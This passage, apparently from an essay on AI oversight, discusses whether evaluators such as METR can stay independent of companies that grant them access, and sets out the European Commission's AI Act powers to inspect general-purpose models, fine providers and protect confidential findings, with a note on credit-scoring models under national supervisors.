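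METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are some evidence that it will criticise a company that gives it access. They are not conclusive, because outsiders can't tell how many criticisms an evaluator chose not to make. The concern that a company can revoke access is harder to answer. An evaluator whose future work depends on a company's permission has a reason to be careful about criticising it, even if the evaluator takes no money and its staff know nobody there. Rotating evaluators would reduce the effect of personal ties but would lose people who have learned how the company's systems work, and the company could still end the arrangement.

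### The European Commission's inspection powers

A regulator with legal powers can inspect an AI system without the company's invitation. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers. These powers apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters.

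The Commission can start by asking for documents and information. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can also evaluate the model itself, either when that information is not enough to judge compliance or to investigate risks that a very capable model could pose across the EU. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and request access through the provider's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. In principle, this allows much deeper testing than an ordinary customer could do by querying the model.

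The Commission can fine a company solely for refusing a request for information, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This gives the Commission leverage that METR and Transluce lack, but it still needs staff or outside experts who can find what a company has overlooked. The power to demand documents is also less useful to inspectors who don't know which documents exist, so people who have worked inside the company have an advantage.

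These powers cover the vendor's general-purpose language model but not the lender's credit-scoring model. For high-risk systems, Article 74 of the Act gives national authorities access to documentation, to training and test data, and in limited circumstances to source code. For banks, the authority will normally be the financial supervisor. These supervisors will have few requirements under the Act to check a credit model against until the high-risk rules begin to apply in December 2027.

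Inspection may not make the evidence public either. Article 78 requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain. An applicant could benefit from a regulator's order to correct a model without learning what the inspectors found.
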